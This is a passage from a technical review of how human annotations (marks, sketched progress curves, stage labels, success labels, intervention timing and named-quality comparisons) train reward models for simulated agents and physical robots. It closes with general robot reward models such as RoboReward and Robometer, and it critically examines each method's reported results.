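To train the final agent, the team combined imitation with reinforcement learning on the learned reward. The simulator recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. The recorded person couldn't answer questions, so the agent couldn't practise conversation this way. Marks made it possible to label episodes with different starts, but training still relied on the simulator to restore the scene whenever needed.

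On a test of placing one named object next to another, the agent trained by imitation alone stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. Human judges also decided whether agents succeeded in 162 scenarios taken from sessions in which people had tried to give the agent difficult instructions. The agent trained on marks did significantly better than the imitation agent, and also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

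Another agent learned from hand-scripted rewards for six simple kinds of task, such as lifting an object or counting. It did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios. The six scripts cover only a few of the things people ask for, and that may explain the poor results as much as the quality of the scripts does.

In live five-minute sessions, people gave the agent instructions and then judged whether it had succeeded. The agent trained on marks had a success rate of 89%, or 93% of the human level (the paper also gives this figure as 92%). It succeeded significantly more often than the imitation agent and finished sooner. The improvement was larger for tasks involving movement than for answering questions. The team didn't train an agent on comparisons between separate episodes, so we can't tell from these results how the two methods compare.

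The team then ran two rounds of training on one kind of request, building a tower. In the first round, people asked the imitation agent for various towers in 55,000 episodes, and the team used the marks on these episodes to train a reward model and a new agent. In the second round, raters marked another 66,000 episodes from the new agent, and the team updated the reward model with both the old and new marks. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people on a test of tower building. This fits the earlier findings that a reward model needs new labels as the policy changes, but 121,000 episodes is a lot of data for one kind of request.

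### The risk of short-sighted rewards

The Interactive Agents Team worries that its method may produce short-sighted agents. Raters may find it easier to judge what has just happened than whether it will help several minutes later, and the loss weights every mark equally. If a person asks for a ball at the bottom of a toy box, the agent has to take out other toys first, but raters had instructions to mark it down for picking up the wrong object. An agent trained on such marks may not take the other toys out. The team suggests modelling judgements of longer interactions, though it expects this could make feedback scarce.

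The learning algorithm may add to the problem because it discounts rewards by 4% for each step of delay. A reward 50 steps away therefore counts for 13% as much as an immediate one.

The sizes of the rewards are also hard to trust. If nearly every rater marks the moment when the agent picks up a cup, training widens the gap in utility around that moment. If half of them leave it unmarked, the squared term shrinks the gap towards zero. An easily noticed event can therefore receive a larger reward than a more important one. Liang and colleagues write that scores learned from preferences are meaningful only for ranking items like those in the training data, which is not enough for an agent that has to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

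### Drawing a curve over a robot video

Annotators can also record a robot's progress by drawing a curve. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, built an interface in which an annotator moves through a video of a robot arm and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that rises as the arm gets closer to completing the task. A green band at the top marks success. One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute.

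Annotators sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. Episodes lasted at most 20 seconds, so even the stacking sketches cover less than seven hours of video. A reward model trained on the sketches then scored all the stored recordings, over 190 hours for the solid objects and about the same for the soft ones. Many of these came from other tasks.

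Annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but often not on the height of the curve, the same calibration problem that scores have. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model $r$ on the order of the frames. If the sketch puts frame $x_q$ more than 0.2 above frame $x_t$ in the same episode, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; 0.1 - (r(x_q) - r(x_t))\}.$$

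If the model scores the two frames 0.50 and 0.45, the loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens.

A second loss, with ten times the weight, trains the model to score frames at least 0.9 if their sketched value is above 0.85, which counts as success, and at most 0.7 if it is below. A sketch therefore supplies comparisons within an episode and a success label that means the same thing in every episode. The marks in the simulated house supplied no such label, because a positive mark could mean a finished task or one step towards it.

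The researchers trained policies entirely from the stored recordings and tested them on the physical arm:

| Task | Familiar objects | Objects not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the green object | 80% | 50% |
| Stack green on red | 60% | 40% |
| Lift the cloth | 74% | not tested |

The results in the first two rows come from only ten starting positions per condition, and the cloth result comes from 50 trials. When the researchers trained policies only on recordings of the task itself, the success rate fell to zero in nearly every test. Much of the benefit of sketching therefore came from making recordings of other tasks usable.

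Early reward models gave high scores to some undesired behaviour, and the policies exploited this. An annotator then sketched episodes that showed the problem, and the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy, usually two or three times. In a separate experiment, an annotator added sketches while a robot arm learned to insert a USB key. With 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the arm's success rate passed 80% within eight hours.

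Sketching suits tasks where people can reliably tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where speed matters.

### Marking the stages of a task

For longer tasks, annotators can mark where each stage begins and ends and let a program calculate the progress in between. A shortcut is to score progress by elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through the video gets 0.5. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, explain why this fails for folding T-shirts. Some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so a fully flattened shirt can get a score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Liang and colleagues found that when elapsed time and the state of the task diverged, most of the models they tested followed elapsed time.

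Annotators for *SARM* recorded the first and last frame of each stage in 500 demonstrations with five stages and 200 others with eight. The program then calculates each stage's average share of the total time and uses it as that stage's share of the progress. For frame $t$ in stage $k$, the label is

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k},$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ is the stage's average share, $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the earlier stages, and $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the stage's first and last frames. Grabbing the shirt and moving it to the centre each take 5% of the time on average, and flattening takes 25%. Halfway through flattening, the label is therefore 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225, whether flattening takes 20 seconds or a minute.

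Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time, so ten seconds of useless tugging at a sleeve count as progress. Annotators also marked serious mistakes, but Chen and colleagues removed those recordings from training. To show the reward model what lost progress looks like, they added frames in reverse order to the end of some clips. The finished model correctly sorted 35 of 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. When trained without the reversed frames, it sorted 30 correctly, and a reward model trained on elapsed time sorted 27.

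The researchers used the model to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should copy, giving full weight to stretches of fast progress and none to stretches where progress reversed. The robot then folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 1 of 12 when it copied everything equally. Starting from a crumpled shirt, it succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, compared with none. When it copied only the demonstrations that took less than two minutes, it succeeded in 7 trials with a flattened shirt and none with a crumpled one, so the benefit of the stage labels did not come only from selecting quick operators.

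Demonstrations contain few of the mistakes a robot makes on its own. For this reason, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SARM2*, also had people annotate about 100 attempts by an early, weak policy. Annotators divided each attempt into segments and labelled each one as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake, which took two to three hours per task. The new model also replaces the stages of a particular task with 21 actions that many tasks share, such as picking, folding and inserting. The robot then went through three rounds of reinforcement learning with no further progress labels. The table compares the results with those of two other rewards, all starting from the same policy:

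| Reward | Shorts, from flat | Shorts, from crumpled | Wiping a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success or failure, recorded by a person | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Robometer, a general reward model, trained further on the same annotations | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| *SARM2* | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

A single success label for a long attempt at flattening shorts doesn't show which movements helped. The three rewards rank in the same order on every test, though some of the smaller gaps could be luck because there were so few trials. Robometer had the same annotations as *SARM2*, so its lower scores reflect the reward model and its earlier training, not the new labels.

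Other recent projects also mark setbacks. Annotators for *HELP* (2026) mark where progress advances, stalls, reverses or recovers, and give each point a signed value. For some recordings, a program proposes these points from the robot's movements, and annotators correct them. *FLORA* requires annotators to describe the visible problem in writing whenever they grade an action as suboptimal or a failure. *Event2Reward* (2026) learns partly from how two moments relate, without giving either a time-based score, an idea similar to the one behind the marks in the simulated house. *ProcVLM* (2026) gets its stage labels from vision-language models instead of people.

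Marking events can also be quicker than giving scores. *Grana* (2026) had 12 annotators work on 100 recordings to compare direct scoring with marking both the stages and the quality of the actions within them. Marking both took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and 90% of the annotations were accepted, compared with 2.6 minutes and 76% for scoring. Marking only the stages took 1.1 minutes, with 96% accepted, but stage boundaries can't show a failure inside an unfinished stage.

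### How much skill the marks need

An annotator can mark progress without being able to operate a robot, and can pause or rewind the video before deciding. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the live corrections that Amin and colleagues used, which require a skilled operator who knows the policy's weaknesses and takes over at the right moment. Chen and colleagues describe their own annotation as "researcher-level", so it still requires some expertise.

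Some behaviours take more expertise to mark than others. Anyone can see that an agent has picked up an orange duck. In the whiteboard task, the robot under the early policy held the board by the lower bar of its stand, and the board tilted with every stroke. The strokes still erased the letters, so a lay rater would probably have marked progress. The researchers labelled these segments as adjustment and gave them no reward, because the grip was inefficient and could topple the board. After training, the robot no longer used this grip.

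Expertise doesn't solve every problem with labels. Cabi and colleagues call their annotators "human experts", but the annotators drew curves on different scales. *SARM2* reports that many fine folding skills were hard to label and that its reward model couldn't reliably detect whether badly crumpled shorts were getting flatter.

*SARM* specified the stages, so annotators only had to mark where each one began and ended. But instructions can only cover problems that their writers foresee, and the bad grip on the whiteboard didn't appear in any of the demonstrations. It would be practical to have lay annotators mark the stages and someone who knows the task review the new policy's attempts for behaviour that the instructions don't mention.

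## Preferences and success labels on physical robots

Recording whether an episode succeeded takes much less work than marking its stages, but in the *SARM2* tests, success labels hardly improved the robot's performance. The same kind of label helped much more in work by Amin and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence, who trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes.

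### From a success label to a flag on each action

Their policy, π\*0.6, is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the new task. After that it improves in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes the controls to correct a mistake.
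2. The value function, which predicts the remaining return, trains on all the recordings so far.
3. A program calculates the advantage of each recorded action, which measures how much better the next 50 steps went than the value function had predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t).$$

4. The policy trains on all the recordings, with each action's flag written as a short text, "positive" or "negative". When the robot goes to work, engineers set this text to "positive".

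Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts a return of −500, meaning 500 more steps. Fifty steps later the sleeves lie flat and it predicts 430 more steps. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +20. If the shirt slips instead and the prediction rises to 520 steps, the advantage is −70. The advantages are only as accurate as the value function, which has to learn from many episodes how much time a slipped shirt adds.

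For most tasks, Amin and colleagues set the cutoff between positive and negative so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions counted as positive, rather than setting it at zero. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they counted only the top 10% as positive. This makes an absolute label relative, because whether an action counts as positive depends on how it ranks against other actions.

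### What practice added

The table shows how much practice each task took and how the final policy compared with the same policy before practice. Throughput is the number of successful episodes per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
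| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level |

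The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the button-up shirts. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for success labels, because no expert intervened. On the other tasks the robot learned from both success labels and corrections, and the researchers didn't train a policy on corrections alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Another experiment targeted one fault, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment.

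Results also depend on how the training algorithm uses the labels. Amin and colleagues tried two other algorithms on the T-shirt data, one that imitates actions more strongly the higher their advantage and one based on a standard reinforcement learning method. Both struggled to improve on the starting policy. The weak result for success labels in the *SARM2* tests may also be partly due to how that project used them.

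### Corrections that come late

Amin and colleagues write that an expert who takes over to correct a robot disrupts its work and does little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. Once the robot folded T-shirts almost as fast as the person collecting the data, anyone would have found it hard to correct.

Experts may also take over too late. Zhu and colleagues, who studied delayed interventions, give the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path. If the expert takes over just before the vehicle hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid trees but not how to stay on course. They measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid, using a scripted expert and datasets of equal size. Agents trained on timely corrections earned an average return of 4,165, compared with 3,343 for those trained on late corrections.

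Their remedy turns the timing of each takeover into comparisons. After taking over, the expert rates the delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that has already happened or that the expert can no longer prevent. The method treats this rating as the amount of accumulated error the expert would tolerate. If an expert with a tolerance of 3 took over, the clip just before must contain more than 3 units of error. A clip from a moment when the tolerance was 2 and nobody took over contains at most 2 units, so it is better. But if the tolerance in the second clip was 4, it could contain up to 4 units, so the method doesn't compare the two clips.

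The Bradley–Terry loss then trains a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. A second loss trains this function on expert actions with random noise added, using the size of the noise as the cost to predict. The policy then learns to copy the expert where there are expert actions and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere.

Human experts supplied the corrections for three simulated driving tasks. In the table, a failure means that the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

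| Training | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed / failures | Left turn: completed / failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 510 | 85% | 61% / 36% | 52% / 45% |
| With ordinary comparisons added | 513 | 83% | 65% / 32% | 51% / 46% |
| With comparisons from takeover times | 928 | 34% | 72% / 24% | 51% / 40% |

For the ordinary comparisons, the researchers collected at least as many answers as there were takeovers, 2,200 of them on the highway. This was a lot of extra work for almost no gain, while the comparisons from takeover times needed only delay ratings. However, a program had chosen the ordinary pairs from clips on which several policies disagreed, and people may find such pairs hard to judge. The method that used takeover times also learned from extra drives that nobody supervised. Without them, its highway distance fell to 833, still well above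 the other methods.

The delay ratings need some care, because the distance fell to 706 when the researchers replaced the experts' own ratings with the delays they had asked the experts to aim for. They haven't tested the method on a physical robot, where a late takeover could break a plate.

### Comparing episodes on named qualities

A success label also leaves out how well the robot did the task. To measure success rates, Amin and colleagues had raters judge several qualities of each episode and combined these judgements into one label. Torne and colleagues keep the judgements separate by having annotators compare episodes on one named quality at a time, a method they call Freeform Preference Learning.

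In one task, a robot arm moves a slice of toast from a tray to a plate, using a spatula or its gripper. The dataset combined 148 demonstrations of varying quality with 128 of the robot's own attempts. Annotators compared 295 pairs and made 1,477 judgements, about five per pair.

For one pair of episodes judged on $K$ qualities, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \sigma\big(r(\tau_k^{+}\mid l_k) - r(\tau_k^{-}\mid l_k)\big),$$

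where $l_k$ is the name of a quality, $\tau_k^{+}$ is the episode that won on it and $\tau_k^{-}$ is the one that lost. The score $r(\tau \mid l)$ is a sum over the moments of the episode, and the score for each moment takes into account everything the robot has seen up to then.

Suppose that in one episode the robot picks up the toast with its gripper and lays it neatly on the plate. In another it uses the spatula, but the toast lands half off the plate. The scores below are invented for illustration:

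| Quality | Score, gripper episode | Score, spatula episode | Annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene | −1 | 1 | Spatula | 0.13 |
| Quality of plating | 1.5 | 0.5 | Gripper | 0.31 |
| Speed | 0.4 | 0.2 | Equal | None |

The reward model learns from these judgements that the spatula is more hygienic and that the toast belongs fully on the plate. The method discards ties, which wastes some information.

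The annotators used 41 different names for the qualities they judged, but many were synonyms. The researchers' chart groups the names into six topics, with 288 mentions of plating quality, 284 of hygiene and 283 of speed. There were 295 pairs, so annotators judged nearly every pair on these same three qualities, and a fixed list might have worked about as well. According to the appendix, the researchers did fix the list in advance for the other three physical tasks, but the appendix also describes annotators choosing their own qualities for folding shorts.

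To train the policy, the researchers picked five qualities for the toast task. The reward model scores every stored episode on each one, and a program rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average hygiene score is −3 with a standard deviation of 2, an episode that scores −7.2 gets −2.1. The rescaled scores then become part of the policy's written instruction, which for one episode includes "speed: 0.5, smooth: -0.8" and "hygiene: -2.1". The policy learns to reproduce the actions of each episode given its scores:

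$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_{t} \ln \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, r(\tau\mid l_1), \ldots, l_K, r(\tau\mid l_K)\big).$$

Bad episodes are useful here because the policy learns from them which behavior gets low scores. When the robot is deployed, an engineer gives the policy high scores as input.

This resembles the flag in π\*0.6, except that the scores describe a whole episode rather than a single action. If the robot handles the spatula well and then drops the toast, all its actions carry the same low score for plating. Torne and colleagues argue that named qualities give a denser reward. They show an episode in which the scores change as each item reaches the table, but their policy receives only the totals.

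### Testing the 38-point lead

Torne and colleagues report that their method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points on four physical tasks. The table gives the success rates:

| Training | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into a chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
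| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Comparisons on named qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The new method's lead is large, but each figure comes from only about 20 trials. On the toast task, the new method succeeded 14 times and the next best 6 times. Two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in 40. On the shorts task, the counts were 11 and 6, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in five.

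The cube task also favours the new method by design. The robot must put the cube into whichever of three bowls the researchers choose at test time. Only the policy with named qualities can be told which bowl they chose, so the others could be expected to succeed about a third of the time. Without the cube task, the new method's average lead is 33 points.

None of the physical tests included the method behind π\*0.6. Success labels were used there only to choose which of the robot's attempts to copy, so the 38 points don't show that comparisons work better than a value function trained on success labels. For that comparison, Torne and colleagues built their own version of the value-function method and tested it in simulation:

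| Training | Rearranging objects: success | Nut on the right-hand peg: throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 4% | 0.71 |
| Value function from success labels | 17% | 0.75 |
| Overall comparisons | 73% to 79% | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Named qualities, weighted imitation | 18% | 0.83 |
| Named qualities, scores in the instruction | 84% | 1.19 |

In the first task, an arm has to put bread and then a can into the right containers without dropping either. Few stored episodes were complete successes, so nearly all had the same label. A comparison can still show that one failure came closer to success than another, which probably explains most of the difference between 17% and 73%. Naming the qualities added little, since the gap between 79% and 84% is smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

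The second task shows the opposite pattern. Nearly every policy could put the nut on the peg, so speed mattered most, and overall comparisons did no better than success labels. The demonstrations were fast on the left-hand peg but always slow on the right-hand one. The policy with named qualities combined "fast" with "right-hand peg" and finished in 253 steps, while the policies trained on overall comparisons took more than 390.

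Unlike the original, the simulated version of the success-label method used a small network trained from scratch and had no expert corrections. It also measured progress over one step instead of 50, so small errors in the value function could easily hide real progress. Its low score of 17% is therefore weak evidence of how π\*0.6 would have done.

The result for weighted imitation in the table is another reason for caution. The weighted imitation policy learned from the same kind of reward model as the method with named qualities, but it copied episodes more strongly the higher their average score. It succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for the method with named qualities. That difference is as large as the one between success labels and named qualities.

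The annotators appear to have been the authors. The paper credits three of them with work that included collecting the preferences, and it describes no other annotators. The comparisons were therefore probably made by experts, and the experiment tests the form of the label more than the skill of the labeller. It does not show whether a lay rater would notice a hygiene problem or a scraped plate.

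Each judgement of a named quality took a little over half as long as an overall comparison, because annotators watched a pair once and then answered several questions about it. For the toast task, the researchers also collected 1,492 overall comparisons, which at that rate would have taken nearly twice as long as the 1,477 named judgements. The policy trained on those comparisons still succeeded only 10% of the time, so the advantage of named qualities on this task didn't come from extra annotation.

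### Peeling with a knife

A robot can complete some tasks without doing them well. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, trained a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. A good peel is long, thin and even, but on their 0-to-9 scale anything above 3 counts as a success, including a short, thick peel.

The paper describes its labels as preferences, but they are absolute labels from a single expert who followed a fixed set of criteria. The expert gave each stroke of the knife an overall score and also judged the thickness of the peel every half second. A table converts both judgements to numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is usually

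$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{thickness}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{overall}},$$

with $\alpha$ equal to 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. If the thickness is badly wrong, only the thickness counts.

For example, a long but thick potato peel gets 0.8 overall. A half second when the peel is slightly too thick has a thickness reward of 0.5, so the combined reward is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.575. A half second at the right thickness gets 0.95, so the labels can be used to identify good moments within a mediocre stroke.

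The robot made no new attempts during this training. After it had learned to imitate the demonstrations, a second network learned small corrections to its movements by copying the same demonstrations again, with more weight on moments that had a high reward. The table gives the success rate and average score over five trials:

| Labels used | Apples | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 60%, score 3.8 | 80%, score 5.9 |
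| Thickness only | 40%, score 3.8 | 60%, score 4.0 |
| Overall score only | 0%, score 1.4 | 60%, score 4.4 |
| Both | 100%, score 7.1 | 100%, score 7.3 |

An increase from 3/5 successes to 5/5 could easily be luck, so the scores are better evidence than the success rates. Neither kind of label helped by itself, and the overall score made apple peeling much worse. A likely reason is that an overall score, like a success label, gives every moment of a stroke the same reward, while the thickness labels don't cover breaks and roughness.

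The reward model ranked held-out examples as the expert did more than 90% of the time, which shows that it learned this expert's standard. Lin and colleagues note that different observers may weigh thickness and smoothness differently, and they leave disagreement between annotators to future work.

### What a demonstration costs

The peeling robot learned from 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. Operators controlled the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop device that moves the tool in all directions. A cucumber stroke took 46 seconds on average. At that rate, 200 strokes take about two and a half hours, plus the time to set up about 33 potatoes. In tests on potatoes, the policy succeeded 10% of the time when trained on 40 strokes, 60% when trained on 100, and 80% when trained on all 200.

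The fastest way to record a demonstration can be useless. Guiding the arm by hand took only 14 seconds per peeling stroke and produced good peels, but the robot failed every time it replayed the recorded movements. With virtual-reality controllers, only two strokes in ten counted as successes.

General-purpose policies need far more data. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks contains 3,500 hours of demonstrations, compared with the tens of thousands of hours used to train π\*0.6. Companies collect more data by having people operate robots remotely, which requires a lot of expensive hardware, or by filming people doing the task themselves.

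Paid filming of chores to train robots has grown quickly. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (CNN, 2026), Yang reports wages of $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. One company, Micro1, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. At those wages, a month of video would cost between $0.8 million and $3.2 million before annotation. The founder of another company told Yang that only about half of the footage it receives is usable. If that company pays the same wages for all its footage, each usable hour costs about $10 to $40.

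An hour of video is also less useful for training a robot than an hour of remote operation, because it doesn't record the commands that would make a robot's joints and gripper reproduce the movements. But according to Yang, Nvidia reported that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to a robot's training improved its success rate by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and unscrewing bottle caps.

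Comparisons of short clips are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 for 5,000 labels, the price of two to seven hours of filmed chores. Their raters watched clips of a second or two and answered in under four seconds. Watching two 500-second attempts at folding a shirt side by side takes more than eight minutes at normal speed, about 140 times as long. Annotators can speed up the video or answer several questions about each pair, but comparing whole episodes still takes much more work than comparing short clips.

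On a physical robot, producing the episodes can take longer than labelling them. The 1,920 attempts at assembling a box would have taken 320 hours of robot time if each had run to its time limit, with people on hand to reset the scene and correct mistakes. A success label adds only a few seconds to each attempt if someone is already watching. Each recording can also be used in many comparisons. The 276 toast recordings could form almost 38,000 pairs, of which the annotators judged 295.

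A few demonstrations can also greatly reduce training time. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail. With a detailed hand-written reward, training took 50 hours and the robot's technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, the robot learned in about six hours and held the hammer better.

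## General robot reward models tested against human judgement

Most of the reward models described so far cover one task, so each new task needs new labels. Several recent projects, including *Large Reward Models* (2026), try to avoid this by training one reward model for many robots and tasks. They start with a vision-language model, which can already recognise a cup or a drawer and follow a written instruction, and train it further on robot videos with known outcomes. An engineer with a new task then writes an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and the model scores the robot's attempts. Nobody labels the new task, but the model still learns from human judgements collected earlier, and someone still has to put the objects back between attempts.

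### Making failures out of successes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scores a whole episode from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this progress score over a success label after a test in simulation. Policies trained on predicted progress learned nearly as fast as policies trained on the true success signal, while policies trained on predicted success did much worse. This is likely because a wrong success label turns a 0 into a 1, while a wrong score is often only one step off.

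Most public robot recordings show successes. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, contains few failures, and a model trained on it alone could learn to give everything a 5. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the video and change the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, describes what happens in a successful video.
2. It plans a different way for the video to fall short at each score from 1 to 4.
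3. A smaller language model writes an instruction to fit each plan.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video and rejects those that don't fit.

A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a complete failure at "clean the pot on the stove" and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. The program also cuts successful videos short and keeps the original instruction, which gives examples of unfinished tasks.

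The training set has 45,072 scored examples. Of these, 7,337 are attempts from *RoboArena*, which human evaluators had already scored from 0 to 100. The researchers used the data to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to output the score. They then measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores on 2,831 test examples:

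| Model | Error, all sources | Error, *RoboArena* attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, no further training | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Trained on *RoboArena* and successes only | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| With changed instructions added | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| With shortened videos added too (RoboReward 4B) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no further training | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |

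Training without the generated failures made the overall error worse than no training. With them, the error fell from 1.45 to 0.85, but most of the improvement was on examples like those the program generated. The generated failures made no difference on the *RoboArena* attempts, which are the better guide to agreement with human judgement because they are real robot attempts scored by people.

The way people checked the test set may also favour GPT-5 mini. An annotator saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, then accepted or rejected the example. This could help explain why GPT-5 mini ranked second of 22 models, ahead of the larger GPT-5.

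### Policies trained on a person's rewards

Lee and colleagues then used the 8B model to train a physical robot arm on two tasks that were not in its training data. They compared it with a person, who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data. The table gives the success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
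|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's rewards produced the best policy on both tasks, but the lead over RoboReward is uncertain. On the monkey task, the policy trained on the person's rewards succeeded 15 times and RoboReward's succeeded 10 times. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The person also gave success labels, while RoboReward gave scores from 1 to 5. This probably didn't put the person's rewards at a disadvantage, because correct success labels worked well in the simulated test.

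Gemini Robotics-ER made errors that a layperson would catch. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

The model saved little human work in this experiment. Training took 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps in an episode, so without the model a person would have had to judge at least 86 episodes per task. Someone who is there anyway to reset the objects could do that in a few minutes. The saving matters more when robots practise many tasks or when thousands of stored recordings need scoring.

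In simulation, more accurate versions of the reward model led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But Metz and colleagues found that a close match with the true reward didn't reliably produce a good agent. They compared very different simulated bodies, whereas the 0.83 comes from versions of one model on three arm tasks. Test-set accuracy may therefore help in choosing between versions of a reward model, but not in predicting how well a new robot will learn.

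### Comparisons without new annotation

RoboReward needs a score for every training video. A failed attempt often has no score, and its progress may rise and fall several times. *Robometer* uses such attempts by comparing them with better ones. Its dataset contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many failures. A program forms three kinds of pair from it:

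| Pair | Which is better | Progress labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts at the same task, such as a demonstration and a failure | The demonstration, or the attempt with the higher existing score | Rising for the demonstration, none for an unscored failure |
| Videos of two different tasks, with the instruction for one | The video that matches the instruction | Zero throughout for the other |
| A demonstration, and a copy with part of it played backwards | The forward version | Falling during the reversed part |

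None of this requires new annotation, but it relies on demonstrations that people have already given and on a dataset that records which attempts failed.

The network, built on Qwen3-VL 4B, learns from three losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}}.$$

To compare two videos, the model processes both and outputs a number $z$. The loss $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with $z$ in place of the difference between the two predicted returns. Because $z$ has its own output layer, the comparisons affect the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

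The progress loss $L_{\text{prog}}$ trains the network to choose among ten levels of progress for each frame. In a demonstration with $T$ frames, the label for frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the third of eight frames gets 0.375. This is the elapsed-time shortcut that *SARM* replaced with human stage annotation. The success loss $L_{\text{succ}}$ trains the network to classify each frame as a success or not, with only the last frame of a demonstration labelled as a success. Both videos in a pair have the same number of frames, so the network can't use length as a sign of quality.

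The researchers trained versions without the comparisons to find out what the comparisons add. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 for random scores. The real videos came from three universities, and none were in the training data.

| Training | Simulated tasks: order | Simulated tasks: success minus failure | Real videos: order | Real videos: success minus failure |
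|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

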